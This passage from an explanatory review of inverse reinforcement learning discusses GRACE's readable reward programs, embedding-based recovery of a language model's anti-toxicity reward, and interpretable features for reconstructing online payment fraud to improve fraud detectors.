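On "go to a door", an agent trained on GRACE's reward even beat one trained on the true reward. The true reward gives credit only for success, while GRACE's programs can also give credit for getting closer.

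The difference in the number of demonstrations is impressive, but the two methods had different inputs. GAIL's reward model learned from images, while GRACE's programs read a grid in which someone had already encoded the type and colour of every object, the properties that the tasks depend on. For both methods, the researchers also counted only the last state of each demonstration as a success, because they knew that a level ends when the agent completes the task.

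GRACE's reward programs sometimes left out part of the task. When the agent had to open two doors in a particular order, the programs often ignored the order. In a task that involved sorting coloured balls into rooms, some programs checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, but not where it had dropped them. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable counterexample, such as a trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes such mistakes. But someone has to know which counterexample to provide, unless the agent happens to produce it during training.

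They also applied GRACE to recordings of people using the clock app on Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, eight each of pausing and running a stopwatch, and about 800 negative examples. The programs read a text description of the screen and reached perfect accuracy on the held-out data. This test was fairly easy because the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, and a program could reject most of them by recognising the clock app. The researchers also ran a harder test, training agents with such rewards on three clock tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, but they report only a learning curve averaged over all three.

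The timer program shows the advantage of readable code. It gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 for the full time. According to a comment in the code, typing the right digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started. An engineer who disagrees can change the code, which would be impossible with one of GAIL's networks.

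### Inferring a language model's own reward

Programs are a poor way to process images or free text. For text, researchers can use an embedding, a list of numbers with which a trained neural network represents a passage. In October 2025, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, proposed embeddings as the features for working out what a language model had learned to prefer. The reward of an output o is

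R(o) = θ·h(o),

where h(o) is the embedding and θ holds the weights. The embedding network stays fixed while the learner fits θ. Each output is treated as a single choice, so a model's feature expectations are just the average embedding of its outputs.

The researchers trained four small language models to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from the original model and one from the trained version, and assumed the trained version's output was better. The maximum-entropy form of their method treats each pair as a choice between two outputs and applies the usual exponential formula to it. They also gave extra weight to pairs whose outputs the current reward ranked in the wrong order or scored almost equally.

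When they retrained an original model using the recovered reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with about 9% using a reward from standard IRL and 4% using the original classifier. The recovered reward had evidently captured much of what the classifier measured, at least on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

However, the experiments replaced the language model's internal representation in the formula with a separate, general-purpose sentence encoder, and the weighted sum with a two-layer network. They therefore provide little evidence about using an aligned model's own representation as the feature list.

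The method's results on recovering the true reward are also mixed. Patel and colleagues write that the version without toxicity labels came closest to the true reward, but in their table its error is larger than that of standard IRL (0.822 against 0.709 for the maximum-entropy form). The version with the smallest error, 0.628, used toxicity labels to find its mistakes. Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints leave fewer candidate rewards, but the candidates don't include the true reward if it depends on something the embedding omits.

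The designer doesn't have to list the features here but still has to choose the encoder, which determines what the reward can depend on. The weight on one number in an embedding can't be interpreted the way a weight on the bridge feature can.

### Fraud features chosen by hand

He, Han and colleagues, researchers at a payment company, still chose features by hand in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They treated fraudsters as the experts and wanted to generate realistic fraud for training detection software and to help analysts see how a fraud unfolded.

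He and colleagues defined all the features themselves. Some describe a payment's amount, its timing, and the card and device used. Others multiply a property of the payment by the outcome of the previous payment. For example, one feature equals 1 when a fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after the system rejects a payment as risky.

The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and a neural network chooses the payments. To update the weights, the learner generates its own continuation from the opening payments of a real fraud. The gap in average features between the real and generated continuations determines the update, as in Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method, with a penalty on large weights.

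Because the features are fixed and readable, an analyst can trace each payment's reward to specific behaviour. In one case, the features with the largest contributions pointed to a fraudster who retried the same amount on several cards after rejections, then did the same with a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule and tested it on other payment histories. It matched 35 of the 885 that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of the 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). The rule would miss most fraud, but a match justifies a closer look.

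The combined features also made the generated data more useful. Adding that data to the training set of the company's main detector raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, by 0.393 percentage points. Without the combined features in the reward, the generated data lowered the AUC by 0.257 points. The study didn't test the same system with a neural-network reward, so it doesn't show whether readable features reduce accuracy.

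In a 30-day trial on live payments, training with the generated data increased the share of fraud that two detectors found among the riskiest 2% of payments. The share rose from 40.66% to 43.85% for one detector and from 41.79% to 44.63% for the other. The detectors identified 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. That is a small sum for a large payment company, although the trial covered only part of the traffic.

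The features also depend on what the company records. He and colleagues tried a public dataset that had no payment outcomes and no reliable card or device identifiers, so they had to drop the combined features and use 34 simpler ones. The generated data raised the AUC of two detectors but lowered it for the other two, including the main one, which fell by 2.5 points. The missing features may not be the only cause, because the dataset also had only 109 fraud sequences.
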